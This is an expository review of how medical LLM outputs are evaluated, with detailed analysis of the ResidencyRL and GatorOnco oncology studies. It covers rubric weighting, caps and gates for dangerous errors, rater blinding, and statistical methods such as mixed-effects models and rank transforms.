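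Lists also favour long responses. Anthropic's Claude models came last among the commercial models in PanCanBench, mainly because their answers were brief. A list can easily include more than a good doctor would write. When physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the ClinConsensus cases, other physicians found that their answers met only 34% of the criteria, about 10 of the 30. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a model no credit for a case until its answer meets 10 criteria, so that scattered points don't add up to a respectable score.

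An LLM can write the list of criteria more cheaply, but its criteria tend to be easier to meet. When GPT-5 wrote the PanCanBench criteria from the fellows' instructions, scores rose by an average of 17.9 points and the best model reached 95.2%. The ranking barely changed, with 18 of the 22 models moving by one place or not at all. LLM-written criteria may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but a hospital that wants to know whether a model covers what its patients need would have to involve its own doctors.

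## ResidencyRL: actionability and a weighted total score for oncology consultations

Patient-specific criteria take a lot of work to write, and a doctor has to learn a new list for every patient. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) used a much shorter rubric for cancer consultations, with six dimensions (called axes), one set of score definitions for all six, and a weighted total.

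In August 2026, a team of mostly Google researchers described ResidencyRL, a method for training a medical chatbot. One LLM plays the doctor in a simulated consultation, another plays the patient, and a third scores the result. Reinforcement learning then shifts the doctor model towards behaviour that scored highly. The team trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases, mostly the everyday complaints that patients bring to an online doctor. The training included no specialist cancer consultations, so the oncology evaluation tested whether the new skills carried over to that field.

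### Three hundred invented cancer cases

Practising oncologists wrote the 300 cases from scratch. The patient has a solid tumour in 240 of them, most often breast (43), prostate (38) or lung cancer (37), and a blood cancer in the other 60. Other clinicians set the correct next steps, and two panels reviewed the cases and the labels.

In each case the model reads the referring doctor's test results and questions the simulated patient. It then submits a list of possible diagnoses, a management plan, an urgency level and a care setting. The text is therefore mainly a recommendation, and the axes suit one:

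| Axis | Covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | Interpretation, diagnosis, tests and treatment | 25% |
| Safety and triage | Warning signs, urgency, contraindications, harmful omissions | 20% |
| Case-specific relevance | Use of this patient's history and results, with nothing invented | 15% |
| Completeness | Tests, treatment, monitoring, follow-up and contingency plans | 15% |
| Actionability and specialist value | Concrete advice at a specialist's level | 15% |
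| Clarity and calibration | Concise organisation and honest uncertainty | 10% |

No doctor used this rubric. The rater was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared each submission with a reference plan. Liévin and colleagues report how often the trained model scored higher than the original Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same case. Their percentages fit 296 cases and not 300, so four cases probably went unscored. The counts below are calculated on that basis:

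| | Trained model higher | Original model higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 77 (26.0%) | 27 (9.1%) | 192 |
| Safety and triage | 33 (11.1%) | 20 (6.8%) | 243 |
| Case-specific relevance | 22 (7.4%) | 21 (7.1%) | 253 |
| Completeness | 103 (34.8%) | 31 (10.5%) | 162 |
| Actionability | 64 (21.6%) | 23 (7.8%) | 209 |
| Weighted total | 127 (42.9%) | 55 (18.6%) | 114 |

The differences in safety and relevance were not statistically significant, but the other four differences were. Liévin and colleagues give no result for clarity and calibration. They also give no average scores, so a tie could mean that both plans were excellent or that both were dangerous.

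The rater may have been biased towards the trained model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had also supplied the scores during training. In a separate test on general consultations, clinicians compared the two models on 97 cases. The automatic score favoured the trained model by a median of 0.61 points where clinicians preferred that model, and still favoured it by 0.31 where they didn't.

Board-certified oncologists compared the two models on 100 of the cancer cases without knowing which was which. They judged that the trained model took more targeted histories, found warning signs earlier and separated immediate steps from routine ones more consistently. It also tended to ask several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone who has just heard that they may have cancer. Liévin and colleagues report these views only in words, without counts or scores, so this review can't confirm the figures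 in the table.

### One definition for every axis

The same five definitions, here in paraphrase, apply to all six axes:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| 5 | Correct, complete and tailored, and a doctor could send it almost unedited |
| 4 | Clinically sound, with minor edits needed |
| 3 | Generally reasonable, but with meaningful gaps or vagueness, or in need of heavy editing |
| 2 | A major clinical error, an important omission, or advice that nobody could use in practice |
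| 1 | Dangerous, fundamentally wrong, invented, or likely to misdirect care |

Because the six axes share one set of definitions, a rater learns five instead of thirty. Every score has a description, unlike in CliCARE, and doctors already judge how much editing a text needs before they could send it. Shared definitions also help with the weighted total, since adding a 2 for accuracy to a 4 for clarity makes more sense if a 2 is about equally bad on every axis.

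The drawback is that the score definitions describe the whole consultation rather than the individual axis. Suppose a plan is well organised but leaves out an essential scan. It should get a 5 for clarity, but it contains "an important omission", which is a 2. A rater who applied the definitions literally would give it a 2 on all six axes, and a developer would see six faults instead of one.

Liévin and colleagues avoided this problem in their rubric for general consultations, which has different anchors for each group of dimensions. A 1 for history-taking means the model asked nothing relevant, and a 1 for communication means it was cold or dismissive. They scored each group in separate calls to the judge, so that a warm tone couldn't raise the score for a wrong dose.

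*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of second opinions, also has one general scale, from 0 to 3, but most of its definitions start from whether the text meets "the criterion". This wording refers the rater back to the dimension being scored.

The Gemini judge seems to have made this adjustment by itself. If it had applied the definitions literally, scores on the two axes would have risen and fallen together, but the two models differed on completeness in 134 cases and on relevance in only 43. So it was applying "important omission" differently for each axis, in ways that aren't written in the rubric. Another judge, or an oncologist, might apply it differently.

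Scores for different qualities tend to correlate even with better wording. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), one model scored customer-service conversations on several axes, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.94. Some of this correlation was real, since a conversation that goes well in one respect tends to go well in the others.

People may show a stronger halo effect than LLMs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the effect in essay marking as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different traits after allowing for the essay's overall quality. On one set of essays, the median correlation was 0.19 for LLM judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two trained human raters. On another, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. Oncologists using shared definitions could therefore separate the axes less clearly than Gemini did.

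A hospital can test whether a judge's view of one dimension affects its scores on others by using texts that are good in one respect and bad in another. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) compares a judge's accuracy on such texts with its accuracy on texts of even quality. A judge whose scores are affected this way will do worse on the uneven texts.

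### Two meanings of actionability

Liévin and colleagues treat actionability as a quality of advice, and their axis rewards concrete recommendations that give "meaningful specialist-level guidance". CliCARE's top anchor similarly requires a measurable, personal plan.

*DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) uses "actionability" to mean how clearly and concisely a summary of hospital admission notes presents urgent or decision-critical information. A score of 5 requires the best possible presentation of all such information, a score from 3.0 to 3.9 means the important information is there but not well organised, and a score below 2 means there isn't enough for a decision. The summary doesn't have to recommend anything, although the judge considers whether it clearly implies the next steps.

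This version suits a summary better but is hard to distinguish from completeness. A 4 requires only "most" of the decision-critical information, so two raters could disagree over the fall in heart function (LVEF) missing from the invented patient's summary, with one giving a 4 and the other a 1. The same could happen when rating completeness without anchors.

DistillNote's results show the same overlap. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored three kinds of summary, which the team wrote with LLMs from more than 64,000 notes:

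| Summary | Average words | Relevance | Actionability | Heart failure prediction (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full note, for comparison | 412 | | | 0.938 |
| Written in one step | 262 | 4.19 | 3.85 | 0.927 |
| Four one-sentence sections | 195 | 3.96 | 3.53 | 0.921 |
| Those sections condensed again | 87 | 3.99 | 3.53 | 0.900 |

Two clinicians also compared pairs of summaries for 18 notes. They preferred the one-step summary to the sectioned one 8 times out of 12 for relevance and 7 out of 12 for actionability. They preferred it to the shortest summary 9 times out of 12 on both. With so few comparisons, none of these preferences was statistically significant, and the clinicians showed almost no sign of distinguishing relevance from actionability.

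Oss Boll and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between the judge and the clinicians, but it comes from only nine pairs of ranks. The judge and the clinicians agreed perfectly on actionability, where the judge's second and third places both averaged 3.53.

The last column of the table reports a more original test, in which the team trained models to diagnose heart failure from either the full note or a summary. This measures whether the text supports a decision without relying on anyone's opinion. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. It fell most for the shortest summaries, although much of that drop came from one of the three models. A summariser that regularly dropped LVEF readings would probably do badly on this test, but one that dropped drug allergies might not, so a hospital would need a separate test for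 each decision it cares about.

### What an oncologist can observe

Raters must rely on intuition to decide what counts as "concrete" or "meaningful." Other rubrics suggest specific things to look for. In *GAPS*, a lung cancer benchmark (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an answer must include, among other things, a threshold with its units and any required timing window. *AI Consilium* deducts a point for missing timeframes and unclear conditions. When a patient has side effects, Zhang and colleagues require a response to cover their grade and management, reassessment, and the consequences for the cancer treatment.

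Put together, these give four questions that an oncologist could answer by looking at the page:

1. Does the advice name the action, with the drug and dose if there is one?
2. Does it give a time?
3. Does it name what to measure afterwards, and how often?
4. Does it give the result that should change the plan, and the change to make?

Not every question applies to every recommendation. A referral, for example, has no dose. Two oncologists should agree more easily on these points than on whether advice is "meaningful", though a hospital would want to check this.

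None of the four depends on the advice being right. In *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (2025), some models gave too little guidance on doses. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave a dose for ulinastatin, an enzyme inhibitor, but it was 10,000 units where the guidelines recommend 100,000. The wrong dose is more actionable than no dose, but it is also more dangerous if a doctor given no dose would have looked it up.

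The original recommendation for the invented patient is "continue trastuzumab, follow up as appropriate". A more specific version might be "give trastuzumab 6 mg/kg every three weeks, repeat the echocardiogram in three months, and stop if LVEF falls below 40%". The drug label instead calls for withholding the next dose and repeating the LVEF measurement in four weeks. The error doesn't stand out because the dose is the usual one and three months is the normal interval between heart checks.

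| | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|
| Action, drug and dose | Drug only | Yes |
| Time | No | Yes |
| Monitoring | No | Yes |
| Result that changes the plan | No | Yes |
| Safe | No | No |

The specific version meets every test of actionability but is probably the worse advice. "As appropriate" at least lets the doctor repeat the scan soon, while the specific version delays it three months and sets a threshold that would let the drug do more damage.

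Under the ResidencyRL definitions, a literal rater would give both versions a 1 on every axis, because both are dangerous. A rater who kept the axes apart might score them like this:

| Axis | Weight | Vague version | Specific version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Safety and triage | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Case-specific relevance | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Completeness | 15% | 2 | 4 |
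| Actionability | 15% | 2 | 5 |
| Clarity and calibration | 10% | 3 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 1.65 | 2.50 |

The careful rater's scores, unlike the literal rater's, show a developer that only one version is vague, but they give the worse advice a higher total.

### How high a dangerous plan can score

The weighted total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. A plan with a 5 on every axis gets 5, and every point lost on an axis costs that axis's weight. A plan with a 1 for safety and a 5 for everything else therefore scores

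5 − 0.20 × 4 = 4.2

With a 1 for accuracy instead, it scores 5 − 0.25 × 4 = 4.0. With a 1 for both, it still scores 3.2.

A plan that scores 4 on every axis is clinically sound and needs only minor edits, but its total of 4.0 ranks it below the plan with a safety score of 1, which is dangerous by definition. The plan that fails on both safety and accuracy outranks a plan that is acceptable on every axis and scores 3.

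Changing the weights can't solve this. A single 1 can pull an otherwise perfect plan below 3 only if its axis has more than half of the total weight, and only one axis can have that much. A weighted average therefore can't make dangerous advice and fundamentally wrong advice each disqualifying.

In practice, a rater who found a dangerous error would rarely give a 5 on every other axis. The shared definitions make this even less likely, because a dangerous response scores 1 on every axis. This overlap makes the separate scores less informative, but it also helps keep high scores on other axes from hiding a dangerous error in the total. It helps only to the extent that the rater reads the definitions literally, which the Gemini judge apparently didn't.

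Each axis's influence on the results also differs from its stated weight. Safety has a larger weight than completeness, but the two models tied on safety in 243 cases and differed in only 53, while they differed on completeness in 134. If every difference was a single point, safety moved the totals about half as much as completeness did (53 × 0.20 = 10.6 against 134 × 0.15 = 20.1). Safety therefore contributed little to the trained model's lead in the weighted total.

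### Caps, gates and separate scores

A rubric can deal with dangerous errors by capping the total, by failing the text outright, or by having no total at all. The first two are easy to compare on four plans, with a cap of 2 and a gate that both apply to any plan with a 1 for safety or accuracy:

| Plan | Plain total | Capped total | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for safety, 5 for the rest | 4.20 | 2.00 | Fail |
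| 4 for everything | 4.00 | 4.00 | Pass |
| Invented patient, vague version | 1.65 | 1.65 | Fail |
| Invented patient, specific version | 2.50 | 2.00 | Fail |

A cap limits the score of a response with a serious flaw, which keeps a single number and ranks the sound plan first again. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which rates the safety of chatbot advice from 1 to 7, limits the overall score to 1 or 2 when harm is both likely and severe. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, limit the score for seeking information to 2 if a model fails to ask for something essential, however many other good questions it asks. They accept further caps for harm avoidance only if the team sets the trigger and value beforehand, so that it cannot choose a cap that suits its results. They have not yet tested their rubric on raters.

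The cap can turn a one-point disagreement about safety into a large drop in the total. A plan with a 2 for safety and a 5 for the rest scores 4.4, but if a second rater gives it a 1 for safety, its total drops to 2.0. Averaging over patients also dilutes the cap's effect. If 95% of a model's plans score 4.5 and the other 5% are dangerous plans like the first one in the table, the average is 4.49 without the cap and 4.38 with it, a difference few readers would notice.

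A gate is a criterion that fails a text whatever its other merits. Chen and colleagues fail any answer with a critical error, such as a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose. Claude Opus 4, one of the models they tested in 2025, triggered 3.3% of the critical-error criteria on factual questions (about 3 of 91) and 25% on the hardest questions, where the evidence was incomplete (about 4 of 16). The second figure is very uncertain because there were so few criteria. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026), a safety score of 0 is a "clinical veto".

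Liévin and colleagues used something close to a gate during training. The best possible consultation earned 3 points and a contraindicated action subtracted 3, so a single one canceled even the highest possible score. The oncology total has no such penalty.

Health professions have long faced this choice. *The Storm Within* describes a nursing exam in which a student who contaminates a sterile needle fails and repeats the whole exam. Examiners call scoring compensatory if strong parts can offset weak ones, and conjunctive if students must pass every part. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable, presumably because a conjunctive result can depend on one noisy mark.

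The scoring rule doesn't always change the outcome. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 9 of 13 surgical trainees passed under either method, but the conjunctive version required trainees to pass only half of the stations, which is much less strict than a veto.

A gate should fail notes only for a narrow set of errors. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a study of AI-written consultation notes, found that at least one judge flagged a hallucination in 86% of notes and an omission in 97%. A gate that fails every flagged note would therefore fail nearly all of them, including the good ones.

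*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* describes a way to choose the triggers for a physical skills exam. Judges decided which steps would put a patient at risk if a student did them badly or skipped them, and only the steps every judge picked counted as essential. Oncologists could do the same for each case before seeing any model's output. For the invented patient, the list would surely include "advises giving the next dose of trastuzumab" but probably not "gives the wrong tumour size".

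Reporting a separate score for each axis avoids combining the axes into a total and shows a developer what to fix. As *Objectify, Don't Delete* points out, one number per note can't identify the criterion that the note failed. In the ResidencyRL results, the trained model beat the original on the weighted total by 127 cases to 55, but only the separate scores show that its lead on safety could be due to chance.

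Separate averages still hide rare dangers, as they did in NPC-RubricBench. Liévin and colleagues also tested the trained model on 200 general consultations in which simulated patients did things such as play down serious symptoms. The model averaged 4.51 out of 5 for overall management, yet it took a contraindicated action in 16.5% of the consultations and missed a warning sign in 31.5%. A hospital also has to choose one model, and if the rubric gives no rule for combining the axes, each reader will make up their own.

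A gate and separate scores work well together. Jiang and colleagues keep a safety flag that no other score can offset, and retain the other scores for analysing errors. They also have raters record each error once and list the scores it affected, which would prevent one mistake from being counted as six when the scores share definitions. A hospital could then compare models first by the share of plans that fail the gate, and use a weighted total only to rank models whose failure rates are acceptably low.

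## GatorOnco: a blind comparison of AI and oncologist treatment plans

In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, a University of Florida study from August 2026, Lyu, Peng and colleagues had oncologists score treatment plans without telling them who wrote each one. Other oncologists had written a third of the plans, and LLMs had written the rest for the same patients. Oncologists gave all the scores, whereas in the ResidencyRL study an LLM did the scoring and the oncologists' opinions appeared only as comments. Lyu, Peng and colleagues concluded that their own model, GatorOnco, plans treatment at the level of an expert.

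GatorOnco started as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team trained it on 282 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than half of them from the university hospital's notes, and then on the hospital's colorectal cancer cases. In the last stage of training, a plan received no reward unless it chose the same broad type of treatment as the oncologists, such as chemotherapy. The reward was up to 50% higher if the drugs also matched. GatorOnco can also search the main US cancer guidelines (NCCN) while it writes.

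### Seventy-nine patients, 237 plans

The test used 79 patients whom the team had kept out of the training data, 60 of them with stage III or IV cancer. Each patient had three plans, one each from GatorOnco, the original Llama 3.1 8B and the hospital's oncologists. The oncologists' plan came from the notes of the patient's first oncology visit. If it was incomplete or clearly wrong, the oncologists who prepared the data completed or corrected it.

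The researchers shuffled the 237 plans, and five oncologists scored them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) for correctness, currency (whether the plan follows up-to-date guidelines), safety, readability and completeness. The main text labels only the two ends of the scale and leaves the definitions to a supplement, so readers can't tell from the main text alone whether a 4 for safety means a trivial or a moderate risk.

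Lyu and colleagues don't state that each oncologist scored all 237 plans, but the standard error they report (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) suggests it. It is 0.038 for the gap between two sources' overall scores. If all five oncologists scored every plan, that standard error would mean an oncologist's overall score for a plan typically differed from the statistical model's prediction by about half a point, which is believable. If only one oncologist scored each plan, the typical difference would be a quarter of a point, and doctors are rarely that consistent. At the ten minutes per text that PDSQI-9 raters needed, scoring 237 plans would take each oncologist about 40 hours.

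### The scores

| Dimension | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Llama 3.1 8B | GatorOnco against oncologists | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | About 2.3 | p = 0.921 | 0.626 |
| Currency | 4.04 | 3.98 | About 2.3 | p = 0.478 | 0.679 |
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.72 | p = 0.9995 | 0.645 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.22 | p < 0.01 | 0.757 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.77 | p < 0.01 | 0.849 |

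(The two figures of 2.3 are a calculated average for correctness and currency together, which follows from Llama's overall score. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.)

Averaged over all five dimensions, GatorOnco scored 4.14, the oncologists 4.00 and Llama 3.08. Lyu and colleagues report that GatorOnco's lead over the oncologists is statistically significant, but 94% of it comes from readability and completeness. GatorOnco and the oncologists scored about the same on the other three dimensions, which matter most for the patient.

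Llama's plans also scored higher than the oncologists' for completeness and marginally higher for readability, although the raters found them much less safe. Plans in this study therefore seem to have scored higher for completeness when they included more, whether or not the advice was good. An oncologist writing a note for colleagues may reasonably leave out what those colleagues already know.

The alphas are high for doctors' ratings, but a panel agrees more easily when some of the texts are plainly bad, as the deliberately bad summaries in the PDSQI-9 study showed. Llama's average safety score was 1.5 points below the other two. If the safety scores had an overall standard deviation of 1.1 points, five oncologists who agreed only that Llama's plans were worse, and otherwise scored at random, would reach an alpha of 0.41. A good part of the observed 0.645 may therefore come from agreement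 that Llama's plans were worse. An alpha calculated without Llama would show how well the oncologists agree about the better plans.

This doesn't explain the high alphas for completeness and readability, where the three sources had similar scores. The oncologists must have agreed about individual plans on those dimensions, perhaps because it is easier to see how much a plan covers than to judge whether it is right.

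### Strict raters and lenient raters

Some doctors give low scores to everything, and some patients are hard to write a good plan for, so scores from the same doctor or for the same patient are not independent. Ordinary statistical tests assume independence, so they give a wrong estimate of how much of a result could be due to chance. If different doctors rate different models, the average scores can also be misleading.

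Suppose a strict rater scores every text two points lower than a lenient rater would. The strict rater happens to get most of model A's plans, and the lenient rater gets most of model B's:

| | Strict rater's scores | Lenient rater's scores | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3.6 |

Model B has the higher average, even though both raters score model A one point higher. The averages mostly reflect who did the scoring. Because each rater saw at least one plan from each model, we can estimate the difference in strictness and remove it. Adding one point to each of the strict rater's scores and subtracting one from each of the lenient rater's gives 4.0 for model A and 3.0 for model B.

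A mixed-effects model makes this correction automatically. Lyu and colleagues used the following one, in the notation of statistical software:

Score ~ System + (1|Rater) + (1|Sample)

"System" is the source of the plan and "Sample" is the patient. The two terms in brackets are random intercepts, which means that each rater and each patient gets a personal adjustment, up or down, that applies to all of their scores. In words, the formula is

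score = baseline + effect of the source + rater's adjustment + patient's adjustment + unexplained remainder

The statistical model's baseline is Llama's average score of about 3.08. Compared with that baseline, GatorOnco's plans score 1.064 points higher and the oncologists' plans score 0.928 points higher. Suppose a patient's plans usually score 0.2 points above average, and the oncologist rating them usually gives scores half a point below average. For that patient's GatorOnco plan, the statistical model would predict a score of 3.08 + 1.06 + 0.20 − 0.50, or 3.84.

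The intercepts are called "random" because the model treats the raters and patients as samples from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary. If a rater has scored only a few texts, the model keeps that rater's adjustment close to zero, since a few low scores could be due to chance.

If every oncologist scored every plan, a strict one would have lowered the scores of all three sources equally, and the averages couldn't mislead as they do in the example. The results fit this, since the gap between GatorOnco and the oncologists is 0.14 in the raw averages and 0.136 after the model's adjustments. The adjustments still help the test detect smaller gaps, because they remove the variation between raters and between patients from the noise.

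### One bad plan, five low scores

The formula has no term for the individual plan. If GatorOnco wrote an unusually poor plan for one patient, all five oncologists would probably give it low scores. The patient's adjustment can't account for those scores because it applies equally to the other two plans for that patient. The model would therefore count the low scores as five separate pieces of evidence against GatorOnco, even though they all come from one bad plan.

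This makes the results look more certain than they are. If 40% of the unexplained variation came from the merits of individual plans, the standard error would be about 0.06 instead of 0.038. GatorOnco's lead of 0.136 over the oncologists would then be 2.2 standard errors instead of 3.6. It would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level that the team reports. The gap between GatorOnco and Llama is large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction.

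The formula also assumes that no oncologist favours one source more than the other oncologists do. With only five raters, one who strongly favoured a source could account for much of a small lead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), which simulated typical rating studies, recommends that researchers use mixed-effects models for significance tests and share their raw data. With that data, others could add the terms that the formula leaves out.

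### Scores as ordered categories

A mixed-effects model of this kind treats every step on the scale as the same size, but ratings, like the UCSF harm grades, only rank texts. On a safety scale, the step from "worrying" to "dangerous" may matter far more than the step from "good" to "very good".

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, point out that the labels 1 to 5 could be replaced by A to E, or by 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing any information. But an average depends on the labels. Suppose model A's three plans score 4, 4 and 4 for safety, while model B's score 5, 5 and 1. Model A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.7. If the top category were labelled 8 instead of 5, model B would have the higher average, 5.7 to 4.0.

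Most researchers average such ratings anyway. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, found that 68 of 85 recent papers treated the steps between ratings as equal, which can also make real differences harder to detect.

To avoid the assumption, Lyu and colleagues analysed each dimension with the aligned rank transform (ART). According to the University of Washington's *ARTool* page, the software tests each effect by first subtracting the estimated influence of all the other effects from the scores. It then ranks the adjusted scores, giving tied scores their average rank, and runs a standard analysis of variance on the ranks. The subtraction is useful in studies that vary two or more things at once, such as the model and prompt length, because ranking the raw scores can distort their results.

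GatorOnco's test varied only the source of the plan. If the team analysed each dimension separately, as its description suggests, the aligned rank transform (ART) had no other effect to subtract. According to the *ARTool* manual on CRAN, adjusting for raters and patients doesn't change the transformation. The procedure then amounts to ranking the scores and fitting a mixed-effects model to the ranks. This may have been an advantage, because Tsandilas and Casiez, in *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, cite evidence that ART is less robust than simpler ranking methods and can produce too many false positives with discrete data, which would include five-point ratings.

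Ranking has its own drawback for safety scores. In the example above, the six scores in order are 1, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so their ranks are 1, 3, 3, 3, 5.5 and 5.5. Model A's average rank is 3 and model B's is 4. B comes out ahead despite its dangerous plan, because ranking treats a 1 only as the lowest score, regardless of how much harm the plan could do. A hospital would have to count the 1s separately whichever method it used.

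The team compared pairs of sources with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores. Syiem and Velloso object that this test still does arithmetic on categories. It treats a drop from 5 to 3 as larger than a drop from 2 to 1, even if a 1 means the plan could kill the patient. They make the same objection to ART.

They prefer to use a cumulative link mixed model instead, which estimates how likely a text is to score at or below each point on the scale and works out the spacing between the points from the data. It can include the same adjustments for raters and patients. Few researchers use it yet. In 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 60 uses of ART and eight of this model.

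### What "on par" can mean

Lyu and colleagues describe GatorOnco's safety and correctness as on par with the oncologists' because the tests found no significant difference, but a small study can easily miss a difference. In the simulations in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a study with 100 texts needed ten or more ratings of each text to reliably detect a gap of 5% of the scale (0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), even when the ratings weren't very noisy. GatorOnco's test had 79 patients and apparently five ratings of each plan.

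A gap of 0.2 points in average safety could be important, because a model would fall that far behind if one plan in twenty dropped from a 5 to a 1. In this test, that would mean four patients with a dangerous plan. To support a claim of equality, the team would have had to decide beforehand what gap was small enough to accept, and then show that the true gap was very unlikely to be larger.

The other half of the claim is that GatorOnco beats open-source LLMs. The abstract describes the blind evaluation as showing this for models in the plural, but the oncologists saw plans from only one, and it was the weakest of those in the study. The team had also tested MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, and Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, using automatic measures of similarity to the oncologists' plans:

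| Model | Average of automatic measures |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.463 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.577 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.581 |
| GatorOnco | 0.600 |

GatorOnco's lead over the 70B model is about a seventh of its lead over the 8B model. These measures are weak evidence of clinical quality, but a blind comparison with the 70B model would probably have been much closer. Stronger competitors also exist. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Google's Gemini 2.5, with access to guidelines, matched the decisions of a hospital's specialist panel in 85% of 300 cases.

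Llama 3.1 8B is still a sensible baseline for measuring the effect of the extra training, since GatorOnco started from it. But GatorOnco could also search the guidelines and Llama apparently couldn't, so GatorOnco's large lead on currency may come partly from the search. Testing Llama with the same search tool would have separated the effect of the training from that of the search.

### The answer key as a contestant

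The automatic tests used the oncologists' plans as the correct answers. GatorOnco chose the same set of suitable treatments as the oncologists for 73 of the 79 patients, compared with 55 to 68 for the other models. The blind test compared the oncologists' plans with AI plans.

The raters gave the oncologists' plans 3.52 for completeness, the lowest score of the three sources, even though colleagues had already filled in gaps. A model that copied these plans exactly would have repeated their omissions and still scored full marks on the automatic tests. The blind test revealed this weakness in the answer key, which is a good reason to have raters score the human texts too.

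It is less clear what the human plans represent. The patients' visits date from 2012 to 2025, but GatorOnco used 2025 guidelines. The team updated old plans to match current guidelines for the training cases, but for the test cases the description mentions only completing plans and correcting clear errors. If the team didn't update the old test plans, the oncologists may have lost marks on currency for not following guidelines that didn't exist yet. If it did, the plans are no longer what the treating doctor wrote. Either way, the test compares GatorOnco with edited clinic notes, and an oncologist who knew that colleagues would mark the plan might have written a fuller one.

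### How blind the raters were

Blinding matters because a rater who knows that an LLM wrote a plan may look harder for mistakes or be more easily impressed. Hiding the names removed the most obvious clue to who wrote each plan, but two others remained in this study.

The raters may have recognised some of the plans. All five are co-authors of the paper and work at the hospital where the notes came from. Two of them also helped prepare the cases. Three oncologists appear to have done this work, with at least two on each case, so at least one rater must have worked on each case. That rater could have remembered the oncologists' plan or even corrected it. Raters from another hospital would have avoided this problem.

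Style can also reveal a plan's source. Lyu and colleagues note that the AI-written plans were consistently organised and easier to read than the clinic notes. Length is another clue. In *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors*, a study of 65 patients, the answers from OpenAI's o1 were significantly longer than the records of the hospital's specialist team.

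*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, an earlier University of Florida paper, found that physicians could not tell text by GatorTronGPT, an older model, from text by humans. That result may not apply to GatorOnco, because whether readers can recognize LLM text depends on the model and the kind of text. Lyu and colleagues do not report asking the oncologists to guess the source of each plan after scoring it, which would have tested the blinding.

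A sound plan may look better straight after one of Llama's dangerous ones, and a rater's standards can drift over 237 plans. Shuffling the plans spreads these effects across the three sources on average. But if all five oncologists read the plans in the same random order, the same plans would benefit from their position every time. The paper doesn't report whether each rater had a different order.

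### Scoring two texts as a pair

Raters can instead compare two texts for the same patient and judge which is better, on a scale from "A much better" through "equal" to "B much better". The best-known example in clinical summarisation is *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford preprint published in a journal in 2024. It compared summaries by GPT-4, which had worked examples in its prompt, with summaries by medical experts.

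Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, and five hospital doctors judged summaries of patients' questions and of progress notes. For each task, every physician saw the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by GPT-4 and one by an expert, in random order. They chose which summary captured the important information more completely, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. The team standardized capital letters, punctuation and line breaks to make the source harder to guess.

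The physicians preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of their answers and the expert's in 19%, and judged the two equal in 45%. On a scale from −10 (strongest preference for the expert) to 10 (strongest preference for the model), GPT-4 averaged 2.3 for completeness but only 0.8 for correctness and 0.4 for conciseness.

One of the paper's examples shows that physicians do guess at the source. A reader assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection, but the expert had. If the reader then trusted the model less, standardizing the punctuation would not have prevented that.

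The two designs differ in several ways:

| | Each text scored alone | Two texts scored as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| A strict rater | Lowers all of the scores | Has no effect on which text wins |
| Both texts dangerous | Both get a 1 | "Equal" |
| A small difference between good texts | Both may get a 4 | The rater can prefer one slightly |
| Work for three sources | 3 texts per patient | 3 pairs per patient, so each text twice |
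| Work for eight sources | 8 texts per patient | 28 pairs per patient |

The paired design gives some of the benefit of a mixed-effects model without fitting one, because the same rater judges both texts for the same patient. Comparing may also be easier than scoring. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2007 finding from machine translation that raters took longer and agreed less when they gave Likert scores than when they ranked the outputs.

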